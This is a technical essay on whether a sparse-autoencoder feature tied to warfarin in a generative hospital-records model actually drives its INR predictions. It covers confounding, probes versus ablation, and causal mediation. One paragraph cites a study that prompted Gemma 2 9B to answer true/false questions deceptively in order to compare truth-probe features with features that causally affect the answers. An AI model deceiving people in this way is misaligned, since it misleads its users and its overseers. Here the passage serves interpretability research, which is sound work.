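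The class result also depends on the setting. In INSPECT, the outpatient dataset, the same kind of comparison gave an odds ratio of 1.08, which was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

If Feature 60 turned out to respond to anticoagulants in general, it would have no clear rise in INR after the class token to explain. It might still contribute to the rise after warfarin, but something else in the model would have to distinguish warfarin from heparin, and that would be the more interesting part of the explanation.

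### Confounding by indication

Insulin lowers glucose, yet FlatASCEND generates higher glucose values after insulin, probably because doctors give insulin to people whose glucose is high. This is confounding by indication, in which the condition that led to a prescription also affects the outcome.

In an invented example, 200 patients have records that look identical so far. Half of them are unstable, and their glucose is about to climb. Doctors at the bedside can often tell which ones, and they give insulin to 80 of the 100 unstable patients but only 20 of the 100 stable ones. The table shows the average glucose quintile afterward.

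| | Unstable patients | Stable patients | All patients in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 4.0 (80 patients) | 2.0 (20 patients) | 3.6 |
| No insulin | 4.6 (20 patients) | 2.6 (80 patients) | 3.0 |

Insulin lowers glucose by 0.6 quintiles in both groups. But patients who receive it end up with glucose 0.6 quintiles higher on average than patients who don't, because most of them were already unstable. A model that learned these records perfectly would generate higher glucose after insulin than without it, and more records of the same kind would not correct this error.

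Forcing the token in doesn't solve the problem, even though the researchers then choose the drug and no doctor is involved. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a simpler case. An expert knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one. A model is trained on the expert's choices, so every opened box in its training data contains a prize. If someone now picks a box at random and enters that choice, the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

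Two formulas express the difference:

P(o | a) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

- o is the outcome, such as the next glucose result.
- a is the action, such as an insulin entry.
- θ is the hidden state, here whether the patient is unstable.
- do(a) means that someone set the action without regard to θ.

The formulas differ only in how they weight the hidden states. In the insulin example, 80% of the patients who received insulin were unstable, so the upper formula gives 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 3.6. Half of all patients were unstable, so the lower formula gives 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 3.0. Without insulin, the upper formula gives 3.0 and the lower gives 3.6. FlatASCEND processes forced and real tokens the same way, so the futures it generates approximate the upper formula. The two formulas agree if the earlier record reveals θ, so a richer record reduces the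 problem.

Warfarin is meant to raise the INR, and doctors adjust the dose to the result, giving more when the INR is low and holding back when it is high. Confounding of the kind seen with insulin would therefore lower the generated INR after warfarin, which makes the +0.052 more credible, if anything.

Confounding can also work in the opposite direction. The MIMIC-IV sequences cover single admissions, so the first warfarin entry may belong to someone who has taken the drug at home for years. That person's INR could already be high from earlier doses, and the warfarin token would then indicate long-term treatment. INR results before the cut reveal some of this, but quintile tokens are coarse. The model could therefore generate a higher INR after the warfarin token without having learned what a new dose does. Feature 60 might also carry information about long-term treatment, and "warfarin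 use" would still be a good name for it.

Controls can help tell these possibilities apart. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 79-million-parameter model on intensive-care records and wrote treatments into the records, much as Sainsbury and colleagues did. Some were "opposite" treatments, which should push a test result the wrong way. When a patient's potassium was high, writing in insulin, which lowers potassium, raised the model's probability of a next result below 5.5 mmol/L by 0.018. Writing in potassium chloride, which adds potassium, raised it by 0.013. Doctors plausibly order potassium chloride after a high result only if they think the blood sample was damaged and the reading false, in which case the next result will be lower.

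The same model did much better on side effects. Insulin raised the forecast probability of a dangerously low glucose by 0.031, while the other drugs tested in that scenario raised it by no more than 0.006. An inert control, the stomach drug pantoprazole, barely changed the forecasts. Doctors rarely prescribe a drug for its side effects, so these are less open to confounding by indication. A generative model can therefore learn real drug effects from hospital records and still fail on the result that a drug is meant to correct. Warfarin's effect on INR is one of these harder cases. Vitamin K, which doctors use to lower a high INR, would be a natural opposite treatment to warfarin.

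A larger or better network is unlikely to solve the problem entirely. Lyu and colleagues fitted a standard statistical model to the same records, and it got the direction of insulin's effect on potassium wrong. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) adds that two simulated arms may also differ because treatments are incompletely documented or because confounding changes over time.

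A model trained on different data had more encouraging results. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) used a research cohort of more than 15,000 people who had planned, detailed measurements. It compared the model's predictions with 41 results from randomised trials. The model predicted the correct direction every time, and in 30 cases the predicted average also fell within the trial's confidence interval. Planned measurements may be part of the reason, since they don't depend on a doctor suspecting that something is wrong. But the model was also about ten times the size of FlatASCEND, and the treatments were different, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

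Besides confounding, a drug order can shift an average of test results by changing who gets tested, because the average includes only the futures that contain a test. Lyu and colleagues noticed that adding insulin to the record after a low glucose result raised the share of futures with another glucose test within the hour from 0.35 to 0.41. Warfarin prompts INR tests, so the warfarin arm may contain more of them, at different times and in different kinds of simulated patient.

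### The prompt-shuffle test

Sainsbury and colleagues tried to separate drug effects from confounding by scrambling patients' histories. For 200 patients, they left the first two tokens of each record in place and put the rest in random order, keeping each event's original time gap. They then added the same drug and comparator tokens as before and generated 100 futures per arm.

| Comparison | DiD, original order | DiD, shuffled | Ratio of sizes |
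|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid → glucose | +0.155 | +0.077 | 2.0 |
| Diuretic → potassium | −0.048 | −0.022 | 2.2 |
| Insulin → glucose | +0.047 | +0.054 | 0.9 |

The two associations that match a drug mechanism fell by half or more, while the confounded one hardly changed. The paper concludes that the model uses a patient's clinical context for mechanistic associations, and that the insulin result is a general bias from the training data.

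The test shows that the order of earlier events affects how strongly the model responds to steroids and diuretics. It is much weaker evidence for a general rule about mechanisms and confounding, because it includes only one confounded comparison, and the size of that comparison is unstable. Insulin's DiD was +0.104 in the main test but +0.047 here in the original order. This test used a new sample of patients and fewer futures, and the difference between the two values is as large as any change that shuffling produced. The comparison between the original and shuffled runs is more reliable because both start from the same records, but the ratios still need confidence intervals.

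Shuffling also leaves some of the context in place. A patient with six high glucose results still has all six afterwards, in a different order. Because a shuffled record is unlike anything in the training data, some of the weaker response could come from a general loss of accuracy.

Confounding may also depend on the order of the record. Doctors give insulin in response to the latest glucose results. When the record is in order, those results already show much of the reason for the prescription, so the insulin token adds less information. Scrambling hides which results are recent, so we might expect the confounded association to grow.

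The three comparisons did not include warfarin, so it is unknown whether its +0.052 would shrink under shuffling. Even a large drop would not show that Feature 60 in particular was responsible, since many other features could encode the patient's history.

### Three days of future and a slow drug

Timing offers another way to distinguish a learned drug effect from a learned patient type. The clotting factors already in the blood when warfarin treatment starts clear at different rates. Factor VII has a half-life of four to six hours, and the review *Replacement of traditional prothrombin time monitoring with the new Fiix prothrombin time* describes its major influence on the INR just after treatment starts. Factor II has a half-life of 60 to 72 hours. If the liver stopped making both factors, about 6% of factor VII would remain after a day, assuming a six-hour half-life, and about 76% of factor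 II, assuming a 60-hour one. Warfarin only reduces the supply, so the real decline is slower.

Patients prone to clotting take five to six days on average to reach their target range, according to *Warfarin Dosing and Time Required to Reach Therapeutic International Normalized Ratio*. The warfarin label on the FDA's website gives a somewhat faster course than StatPearls does, with an effect generally within 24 hours and a peak that may take 72 to 96 hours.

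FlatASCEND's futures are short by comparison. In a separate check on 200 MIMIC-IV patients, Sainsbury and colleagues generated 200 tokens per patient. The generated tokens covered a median of three days, compared with four days in the real records. The futures in the drug test may have had a different length, but if they were similar, about half ended before most warfarin patients would have reached their target range.

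We would therefore expect a small DiD from a model that had learned the drug's time course well, but also from one that had learned a weak link between warfarin patients and high INR. The average over the whole future can't separate the two, but a DiD for each day could. A learned drug effect should be close to zero on the first day and grow over the next few. A difference that appears within hours and stays flat would suggest an association with the kind of patient who receives warfarin. The blocking rule complicates this prediction because a single dose acts for only two to five days, according to the FDA label, and the simulated patient may never get another.

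To produce a flat difference, the model would need only a signal that the patient takes warfarin and a link from that signal to high INR tokens. To produce a growing difference, it would have to combine the warfarin token with the time that has passed since, and Feature 60's activation at the warfarin token could supply at most one of those two pieces of information.

### Two versions of the model

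Feature 60 and the +0.052 may belong to different networks. Feature 60 comes from the 239-token version of FlatASCEND. Sainsbury and colleagues write that they used this version only for head-to-head comparisons within a drug class, and used the 220-token version, with its drug classes, for all other analyses. In the paper on Feature 60, they also attribute the drug tests to the 220-token version.

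This is hard to reconcile with the results, because a vocabulary with a single token for all anticoagulants could not produce one result for warfarin and another for the class. The class vocabulary may have listed warfarin separately, or the warfarin test may have run on the 239-token version. If the warfarin test's unnamed comparator was another anticoagulant, the test would count as a head-to-head comparison within a class, and the description would be consistent.

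If the +0.052 does come from the 220-token version, Feature 60 can't explain it, because that network has its own weights and internal states. The feature could only explain a warfarin–INR association in the 239-token version, and that association might be larger than 0.052, smaller, or absent. Researchers would have to measure it against a named comparator before looking for the feature's part in it.

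## Why responding to a drug does not show an effect on the prediction

Suppose that a new test finds a warfarin–INR association in the 239-token version of FlatASCEND, the one that contains Feature 60. It is then tempting to argue like this:

1. Feature 60 becomes active when the record contains warfarin.
2. The model generates higher INR values after a warfarin token than after a comparator token.
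3. Therefore, Feature 60 produces the higher INR values.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. The premises show that the warfarin token affects both Feature 60 and the INR prediction, but not that Feature 60 affects the prediction. Suppose every patient on warfarin carries a card that warns doctors about the drug. Starting warfarin leads to both a card and a higher INR, but taking the card away would not lower the INR.

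More experiments on the drug token wouldn't show whether Feature 60 affects the INR prediction. Replacing warfarin with the comparator in the same record changes both the feature and the prediction, but it also changes everything else in the model's state that depends on the token. The replacement therefore can't show which part of the state raised the predicted INR.

The argument also requires that the layers after layer 6 use Feature 60's direction to predict INR, and not something else that accompanies warfarin. The information about warfarin could instead come from another SAE feature, from the reconstruction error, or from later positions where Feature 60 is inactive.

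### Represented and used information

Hu and colleagues distinguish the information a network represents from the information its later computations use. They compare this to human vision, where researchers can work out an object's category from activity in many parts of a person's visual system, but only some of these signals predict how the person will classify the object. Similarly, language models encode linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on.

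Researchers usually look for represented information with a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts some property from a network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is there. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts how Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses it. They found the direction that a probe relied on, removed it from the state and measured how much the model's performance changed. A probe's accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how much the model depended on the property.

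In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) also found that the SAE features that best matched a concept were mostly not the ones the model's answer was most sensitive to. They instructed the language model Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They then ranked the model's 16,384 SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched that of an existing probe for whether a statement is true, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

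Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The shared features' larger effect is expected, because the researchers had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. The small overlap between the lists is more informative, because it means that most of the features that best matched a truth detector were not among those that most affected the model's answer.

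FlatASCEND probably uses its information about warfarin for something. After a dose, it has to predict when the next event will happen and what it will be, which could be another dose, a heparin entry or an unrelated blood test. Feature 60 could help with any of these predictions without affecting which INR quintile the model generates.

### A perfect correlation with no effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example of a feature that is perfectly correlated with an output but has no effect on it. The internal state consists of two numbers that are always equal. A probe uses the first number, and the model's output depends only on the second.

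In the warfarin version of the same example, the state at layer 6 has two numbers, A and B, which are both 1 after warfarin and both 0 after the comparator. Feature 60 is A. The later layers add B to the predicted INR and do not use A.

| | A (Feature 60) | B | Rise in predicted INR |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the comparator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After warfarin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the comparator, with Feature 60 switched on by hand | 1 | 0 | 0 |

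A probe that predicts the rise in INR from Feature 60 fits the first two rows perfectly, with a slope of 1. This slope implies that increasing Feature 60 by 1 would raise the predicted INR by 1. The last row shows that the true effect is 0.

Collecting more records would not reveal the mistake, because the state in the last row never occurs in one. In fact, the records are compatible with any effect at all. Suppose the later layers compute the rise as

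rise = B + t × (A − B)

where t is some fixed number. A and B are equal in every record, so the term with t is always zero and the rise is 1 after warfarin and 0 after the comparator, whatever t is. But if a researcher increases A by 1 and leaves B alone, the predicted INR changes by t. If t is 1, Feature 60 is responsible for the whole association. If t is 0, it does nothing. If t is −1, Feature 60 lowers the predicted INR, even though it is active exactly when the INR is high.

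### The non-identification result

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define the effect of an edit to a model's internal state, to a first approximation, as

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

- H is the internal state at the chosen layer, over all positions except the first.
- F(H) is the output of interest, for example the log-probability that the next INR result is in the top quintile.
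- Δ(H) is the edit. To ablate Feature 60, a researcher subtracts its activation times its direction wherever it is active.
- ∇F(H) is the gradient, a list that gives the change in the output per unit of change in each number in the state.
- E is the average over records.

The formula multiplies the change in each number by the output's sensitivity to that number, adds the products, and averages the total over the records. Guo and colleagues call α the intervention attribution.

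Now let V be the set of all directions in which the observed states differ from one another, including combinations of these directions. In the warfarin example, V is the line along which A and B are equal. Take any direction ζ at right angles to V, and any observed state x₁. Then a model with the output function

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

gives the same output as the original at every observed state, because the added term is zero there. Every statistic based only on observed states and outputs is therefore the same for both models. This includes correlations, probe coefficients and the top-1 fraction. The effect of the edit, however, differs by ūᵀζ, where ū is the average edit. If ū points even slightly outside V, one can choose ζ to make the effect any number, positive or negative. So the observations determine neither the size of the effect nor its sign.

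The result assumes that the output changes smoothly with the state, and that the edits and gradients are not so erratic that their averages are undefined. More importantly, it assumes that F_ζ counts as a possible model. Someone who knew enough about the later layers to rule out such functions might be able to infer the effect from observations. The result limits only what one can learn from observations, since anyone who has the network can compute its gradient directly.

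The language-model experiments of Guo and colleagues almost completely met the condition that the average edit points outside V. They compared prompts in groups of at most 11, whose states can differ in at most ten independent directions. Typically, more than 99.9% of the length of a fixed push along a feature's direction lay outside V.

FlatASCEND has many more records and only 384 numbers per position. Its states at a given position probably vary in all 384 directions, so the exact construction above may not apply. The practical problem would remain, because removing Feature 60 but no other trace of warfarin may produce a state that occurs in no record, and the records show the model's output only for states that do occur.

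### Three reasons why a probe gets the effect wrong

A probe turns an observed association into a prediction about an edit by multiplying its slope by the average size of the edit. Guo and colleagues call this prediction ρ and split its error into three parts:

ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

- s, the Stein residual, arises when the output doesn't change in a straight line.
- c, the omitted-variable term, arises when other parts of the state change along with the feature.
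- e, the edit–gradient covariance, arises when the edit is larger in records where the output is more (or less) sensitive to it.

They give one small example of each, in which the other two terms are zero. The states in each example are equally likely, except that the two equal numbers can follow any distribution as long as they are not constant.

| Source of the error | Possible states | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction (ρ) | Attribution (α) |
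|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | Two equal numbers | The second number | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Stein residual would matter for Feature 60 if, for example, the predicted INR rose steeply when the feature first became active and then levelled off. A regression over all records would average over the steep and flat parts, whereas a small edit to a strongly activated feature would move the prediction only along the flat part.

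The omitted-variable term is the problem in the warfarin example. It is serious for FlatASCEND because the effect a probe measured for Feature 60 would include some of the influence of other items that hospitals routinely record near warfarin, such as heparin and INR tests.

The covariance term matters especially for ablation, because ablation removes a different amount from each record. It removes nothing where Feature 60 is inactive, presumably at most positions. If the feature is most active in patients whose INR prediction is most sensitive to it, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity understates the feature's influence.

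The last row of the table also shows that a gradient can't replace an ablation, because a gradient describes a small change and removing a feature completely can be a large one. Setting the state to 0 in that row changes the output from 1 to 0 in half the cases and does nothing in the other half, so the true average change is −0.5. The probe happens to be right, but the attribution is twice the true size.

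### How large the gap is in language models

Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters on four language models (GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B), each with an existing SAE. The models did 11 kinds of task, such as naming a country's capital, adding two numbers and giving the last letter of a word. Guo and colleagues selected features with a discovery score, which measures how much a feature's activity helps predict the model's output. They then compared the probe's prediction with the attribution and with the results of real edits.

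Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only about a quarter as large, so this feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the gap between a feature's discovery score and its effect on the prediction but doesn't show how common that gap is.

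For a fixed push along a selected feature's direction, the median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. The attribution was more accurate than the coefficient, since it almost exactly matched what happened when the researchers made small pushes. It was still right about the direction of the change for nearly all features when the push was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that size it was off by more than half for most features.

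The researchers also ablated features one at a time. When an ablation changed the output, gradients correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, and probes in 17–35%. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The probes scored lower partly because the study counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, around a third of the selected features had a real attribution but a probe prediction of practically zero. Almost all of them were never active at the last position of the prompt, the only position the probe used.

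The same thing could easily happen with Feature 60. It is active mainly at warfarin tokens, but FlatASCEND may predict an INR result from a position several events later. A probe that used only that later position could miss the feature's influence completely. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly solved this problem in the language models, but they still overstated the effects.

The figures of 2.8% to 4.6% can't be applied to a 14.5-million-parameter model of hospital records. They also depend on a design in which each probe compared only prompts of the same length with the same answer. But in the hospital-records model too, a feature can be a strong statistical predictor of an output and have little influence on it.

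### Effects on a feature's own token

Feature 60 appears to respond to a single word and its variants. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) call features like this single-token features in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* If single-token features reliably affected the output, we would have some reason to expect Feature 60 to affect it too.

The researchers removed single-token features from language models at the positions where they were active and measured the change in the logit of each feature's own token (the score that the model converts into a probability). For example, a feature for "triangle" counted as having an effect if removing it lowered the score of "triangle". They did this at 208 layers across seven combinations of a model and a family of SAEs. In 178 of the 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the score of their own token significantly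 more than removing other features of similar strength did.

This is good evidence that single-token features tend to have some effect. The way the features were selected doesn't seem to fully explain the result. The researchers had picked features whose directions resembled the vector of one token, but when they compared some of them with other features that resembled a token's vector just as closely, the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

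The effects were often small, however. Removing a feature that responds to ordinary nouns lowered the score by 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of the token by about 6%. Removing a feature for a number lowered the score by 0.522 on average.

When a feature was removed, other features could also often make up for it. The researchers used the state at the same layer to estimate how the feature's own token ranked among all possible tokens, before and after the removal. With LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama models, the token stayed within twice its original rank for 96–98% of the features, compared with 62–71% with GemmaScope for the two Gemma 2 models. So a feature can have a statistically significant effect on its own token even when the rest of the state contains nearly everything the model needs to predict that token.

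It is hard to guess which family Feature 60 would resemble. FlatASCEND's SAE keeps a fixed number of features active, as LlamaScope's do in training, but Cho and colleagues found that this design choice alone did not explain the difference between the families. They suspect other aspects of the SAEs' training.

Even a large effect on the feature's own token would not answer the question about INR. The researchers measured the score at positions where the feature was active, when the model had just processed that token and was predicting the next one. The equivalent test for Feature 60 would check whether the model predicts another warfarin entry right after the first. Since hospital patients take the drug daily, the feature could plausibly contribute to that prediction even if it had nothing to do with INR.

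A small calculation shows how the two effects can differ. FlatASCEND scores each token by comparing its vector with the final state. Suppose that Feature 60 has an activation of 2 and the direction (0.8, 0.6), so it adds (1.6, 1.2) to the state, and that the last two layers pass this on unchanged. Let the vector for warfarin be (1, 0) and the vector for a top-quintile INR be (−0.6, 0.8). Removing the feature then changes the two scores as follows:

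- Warfarin falls by 1 × 1.6 + 0 × 1.2 = 1.6.
- Top-quintile INR falls by −0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.

In the real model, the last two layers could turn the feature's contribution into an effect on INR, but measuring the effect on warfarin's own score wouldn't show whether they do.

Even if Feature 60 affects the INR tokens, it might not explain the warfarin–INR association, which is about the average quintile of INR results. If it pushed the final state towards the part of the vector that all five INR tokens share, removing the feature would lower their scores equally. The model would then generate fewer INR results, but at any given position the odds of a high result relative to a low one would stay the same.

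A feature can also affect an output without responding to the matching input. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy network whose true features were known. The network stored some pairs of features as opposite directions along one line. In five such pairs, the SAE unit that matched the line was never active for one member, so removing the unit had no effect on that member. But pushing the state along the unit's direction changed the output for that member and hardly anything else.

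If manually increasing Feature 60 raised the generated INR, that would show that the feature's direction can affect the model's output, but not that the warfarin token raises the INR by activating the feature.

### What observational evidence is good for

Studying when features are active is still useful because it finds candidate features to test with little computation. A single pass through the records gives the activation of all 3,072 features at every position. The main warfarin test took 200,000 simulated futures, and repeating it with each feature removed in turn would take about 614 million.

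The candidates are also much better than random ones. Tiwari and colleagues found only 12 features that were in both of their top-100 lists, but chance would give fewer than one. They got better results when they considered how active each feature was as well as its direction. Removing 16 features chosen this way flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that best matched the probe's direction.

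Guo and colleagues also consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates. In their tests, features selected by attribution usually had larger effects on new prompts than features selected by observation, but in Gemma 2 2B their discovery score did better on average. Because Feature 60 responds so selectively to warfarin, testing it makes far more sense than testing a random feature.

Observing where a feature is active can also rule out some explanations, because ablating a feature changes nothing at positions where it is inactive. If Feature 60 were active at only one in ten warfarin tokens, and nowhere later in the record, it could not contribute to the association in the other nine in ten patients. To account for the average rise of 0.052 quintiles that Sainsbury and colleagues reported, it would have to raise the generated INR by about half a quintile in each patient where it was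 active.

For some purposes, it is enough to know what a feature responds to. Someone can check whether layer 6 distinguishes patients on warfarin from other patients, or use the features to search for similar records, without knowing how those features affect the INR prediction. "Warfarin identity" describes what Feature 60 responds to, and it could be accurate even if ablating the feature did not change the INR prediction.

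## What mediation means and what removing a feature can show

Mediation occurs when a cause affects an outcome through an intermediate variable. To test whether Feature 60 mediates the warfarin–INR association, researchers have to change the feature, leave the drug token alone, and measure how much of the association remains. The definitions they need come from research on people, where the intermediate variable might be a habit or a side effect.

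### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may have its own effect on the disease. Pearl separates three quantities:

- The total effect is the change in the disease when a patient takes the drug and as much aspirin as the headaches call for.
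- The natural direct effect is the change when the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is the change when the patient doesn't take the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

In FlatASCEND, the drug token takes the place of the drug, Feature 60 the place of the aspirin, and the generated INR the place of the disease. Let Y(drug, feature) be the average generated INR quintile. The first entry is 1 for the warfarin token and 0 for the comparator. The second is 1 if Feature 60 has the activations it would have after warfarin, and 0 if it has those it would have after the comparator. Here are invented values for the four combinations:

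| | Feature 60 as after warfarin | Feature 60 as after the comparator |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin token | Y(1,1) = 3.052 | Y(1,0) = 3.040 |
| Comparator token | Y(0,1) = 3.020 | Y(0,0) = 3.000 |

Y(1,1) and Y(0,0) are ordinary runs of the model, and the difference between them is the total effect, 0.052. The other two are mixed cases that researchers have to create by editing the internal state. They allow two measurements of the indirect effect:

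- Removal keeps the warfarin token and gives Feature 60 its comparator activations. The INR falls by Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) = 0.012.
- Insertion keeps the comparator token and gives Feature 60 its warfarin activations. The INR rises by Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) = 0.020.

Feature 60 therefore accounts for 23% of the association by removal and 38% by insertion, and both figures are correct. The insertion figure is Pearl's natural indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls it the "pure" natural indirect effect and calls the removal figure the "total" natural indirect effect, which is easy to confuse with the total effect.

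The direct effect also has two values, 0.040 with the feature at its comparator activations and 0.032 with the feature at its warfarin activations. Each adds to a different indirect effect to give the total of 0.052 (0.040 + 0.012 and 0.032 + 0.020). Pearl's two natural effects, 0.040 and 0.020, add up to 0.060, which is more than the total.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to gender bias in language models. One model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1, which gives the total effect. They measured a neuron's indirect effect by insertion, keeping "nurse" but setting the neuron to the value it would have had after "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man"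 but held the neuron at the value it had after "nurse".

### Why removal and insertion disagree

In the warfarin example, the two measurements differ because the feature is partly redundant. The later layers also receive other signals of warfarin, and they respond less to Feature 60 when those signals are present. Removing the feature after warfarin therefore has little effect. After the comparator, the other signals are absent, so inserting the feature has a larger effect.

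Two copies of a signal aren't enough to produce this. If the later layers simply add the copies together, removal and insertion agree. The copies are redundant in the relevant sense only if the response levels off, so that the second adds less than the first. The size of the disagreement is

Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) − Y(1,0) + Y(0,0) = −0.008

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls this quantity the mediated interaction. It is negative if the signals overlap, zero if they add up, and positive if they depend on each other. The extreme cases show how far apart the two measurements can be. The total effect in each row is 1.

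| How Feature 60 and the other signals combine | Y(0,0) | Y(1,0) | Y(0,1) | Y(1,1) | Removal | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each adds its own share | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells a medical example of the last row. A drug activates certain proteins in the body, then works with them to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect on the disease alone. Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, although the treatment works.

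An experiment that only removed features would not detect Feature 60's effect if either signal were enough on its own, and one that only inserted features would not detect it if both signals were needed. It is therefore worth running both, even on a small budget.

Vig and colleagues found that the indirect effects of individual attention heads in the GPT-2 models they tested added up to nearly the effect of changing all heads at once, with a gap of at most 11.3%. Neurons, however, interacted strongly. In GPT-2 small, the effects of single neurons added up to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3.

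Part of that gap may come from the scale. Vig and colleagues measured proportional changes in a ratio of probabilities, and such changes multiply. If ten neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.6, their separate effects would be 0.6 each and add up to 6, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 110. Changes in an average quintile don't multiply this way, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to FlatASCEND. The gap still shows that one unit can have a small effect when a group has a large one, and that how the two compare depends on the scale used to measure the outcome.

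### What is easier in a model than in patients

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. To find the natural direct effect of the headache-causing drug, a researcher has to give treated patients the amount of aspirin they would have taken untreated. Pearl points out that this requires observing the same patients both with and without the drug. Randomly assigning both the drug and the aspirin doesn't generally solve the problem, because nobody can go back and observe the same patients under the other condition. Pearl (2014) says in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* that researchers abandoned natural effects for nine years after Robins and Greenland noted this limitation in 1992. Current methods avoid this problem by making assumptions that data cannot test. Naimi (2014) discusses some of these as "cross-world" assumptions, since they link outcomes in situations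 that can't occur together.

Researchers can run a neural network on the same record under different interventions. They can run FlatASCEND on a record that ends with the comparator token, save Feature 60's activation, and then run it again with warfarin in place of the comparator and Feature 60 set to the saved activation. Vig and colleagues make the same point about sentences, for which they could compute the model's output under any intervention.

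The experimenter also assigns the drug token, so nothing about the patient influences which arm a record goes into. Confounding by indication may still have shaped the association the model learned, but it doesn't bias the estimate of how much of that association passes through Feature 60 and how much through the rest of the network.

Researchers who can ablate a feature also don't need the usual statistical shortcut for mediation, because ablation actually changes the intermediate variable. The shortcut compares a regression that predicts the outcome from the treatment alone with one that also includes the intermediate variable. If the treatment's coefficient shrinks in the second regression, the analyst attributes the difference to mediation. Pearl explains that including a variable in a regression doesn't disable the paths that run through it. The regression only compares cases in which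 the variable has the same value, and those cases may differ in other ways.

Activations are harder to match between the two arms once the model starts generating events. At the drug token, both arms have the same history, so Feature 60's activation after warfarin can be matched to its activation after the comparator. Ten events later, one arm may have an INR result where the other has a potassium result, and it is unclear which activation to copy. Researchers can avoid this problem by editing the feature only at the drug token, or by running both arms on the same fixed continuation.

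Random sampling is another difficulty. The 95% interval that Sainsbury and colleagues reported for the association extends 0.014 quintiles on either side of 0.052. An indirect effect of 0.012 is smaller than that. Using the same patients and the same random draws with and without the edit would cancel some of the noise. For a single prediction, no sampling is necessary, because the model's probabilities give the expected quintile directly:

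Y = Σ_q q p_q / Σ_q p_q

Here p_q is the probability that the next event is an INR result in quintile q. Dividing by the sum means that Y reflects how high the INR would be, regardless of how likely the test is.

### Routes from the warfarin token to an INR prediction

Feature 60 has a separate activation at every position in the record, so "removing the feature" can mean several different edits. In the incident-user test, the drug token comes last in the shortened record, so FlatASCEND predicts the first generated event from the vector at that token. Feature 60's contribution to that vector can affect the prediction through the last two layers without passing through another position.

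For any later prediction, the information has to move. Suppose that the first generated event is a creatinine result:

MED:ANTICOAGULANT:WARFARIN → LAB:CREATININE:Q3 → ?

Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 can read Feature 60's contribution at the warfarin token and copy it to the creatinine position. But heads in the first six layers may have already copied information about warfarin there from earlier versions of the token's vector, and an edit at layer 6 cannot undo that. The table lists the main routes and what removing Feature 60 does to each.

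| Route to the prediction | Feature 60 removed at the warfarin token only | Feature 60 removed at every position |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 60 at the warfarin token, copied by layers 7 and 8 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Other parts of the state at the warfarin token, copied by layers 7 and 8 | Open | Open |
| An early copy that activates Feature 60 at the creatinine position | Open | Blocked |
| An early copy that other features or the reconstruction error represent | Open | Open |
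| A generated event that warfarin made more likely, such as a high INR result | Partly open | Partly open |

The last route exists because the model adds its own output to the record. Warfarin may make the first generated INR result slightly higher, and that result is then part of the input when the model predicts the second. Some of the rise in later results may therefore come from the earlier ones, without further use of the warfarin token. Removing Feature 60 weakens this route if the feature helped raise the first result, or if it is active on that result and helps raise the next.

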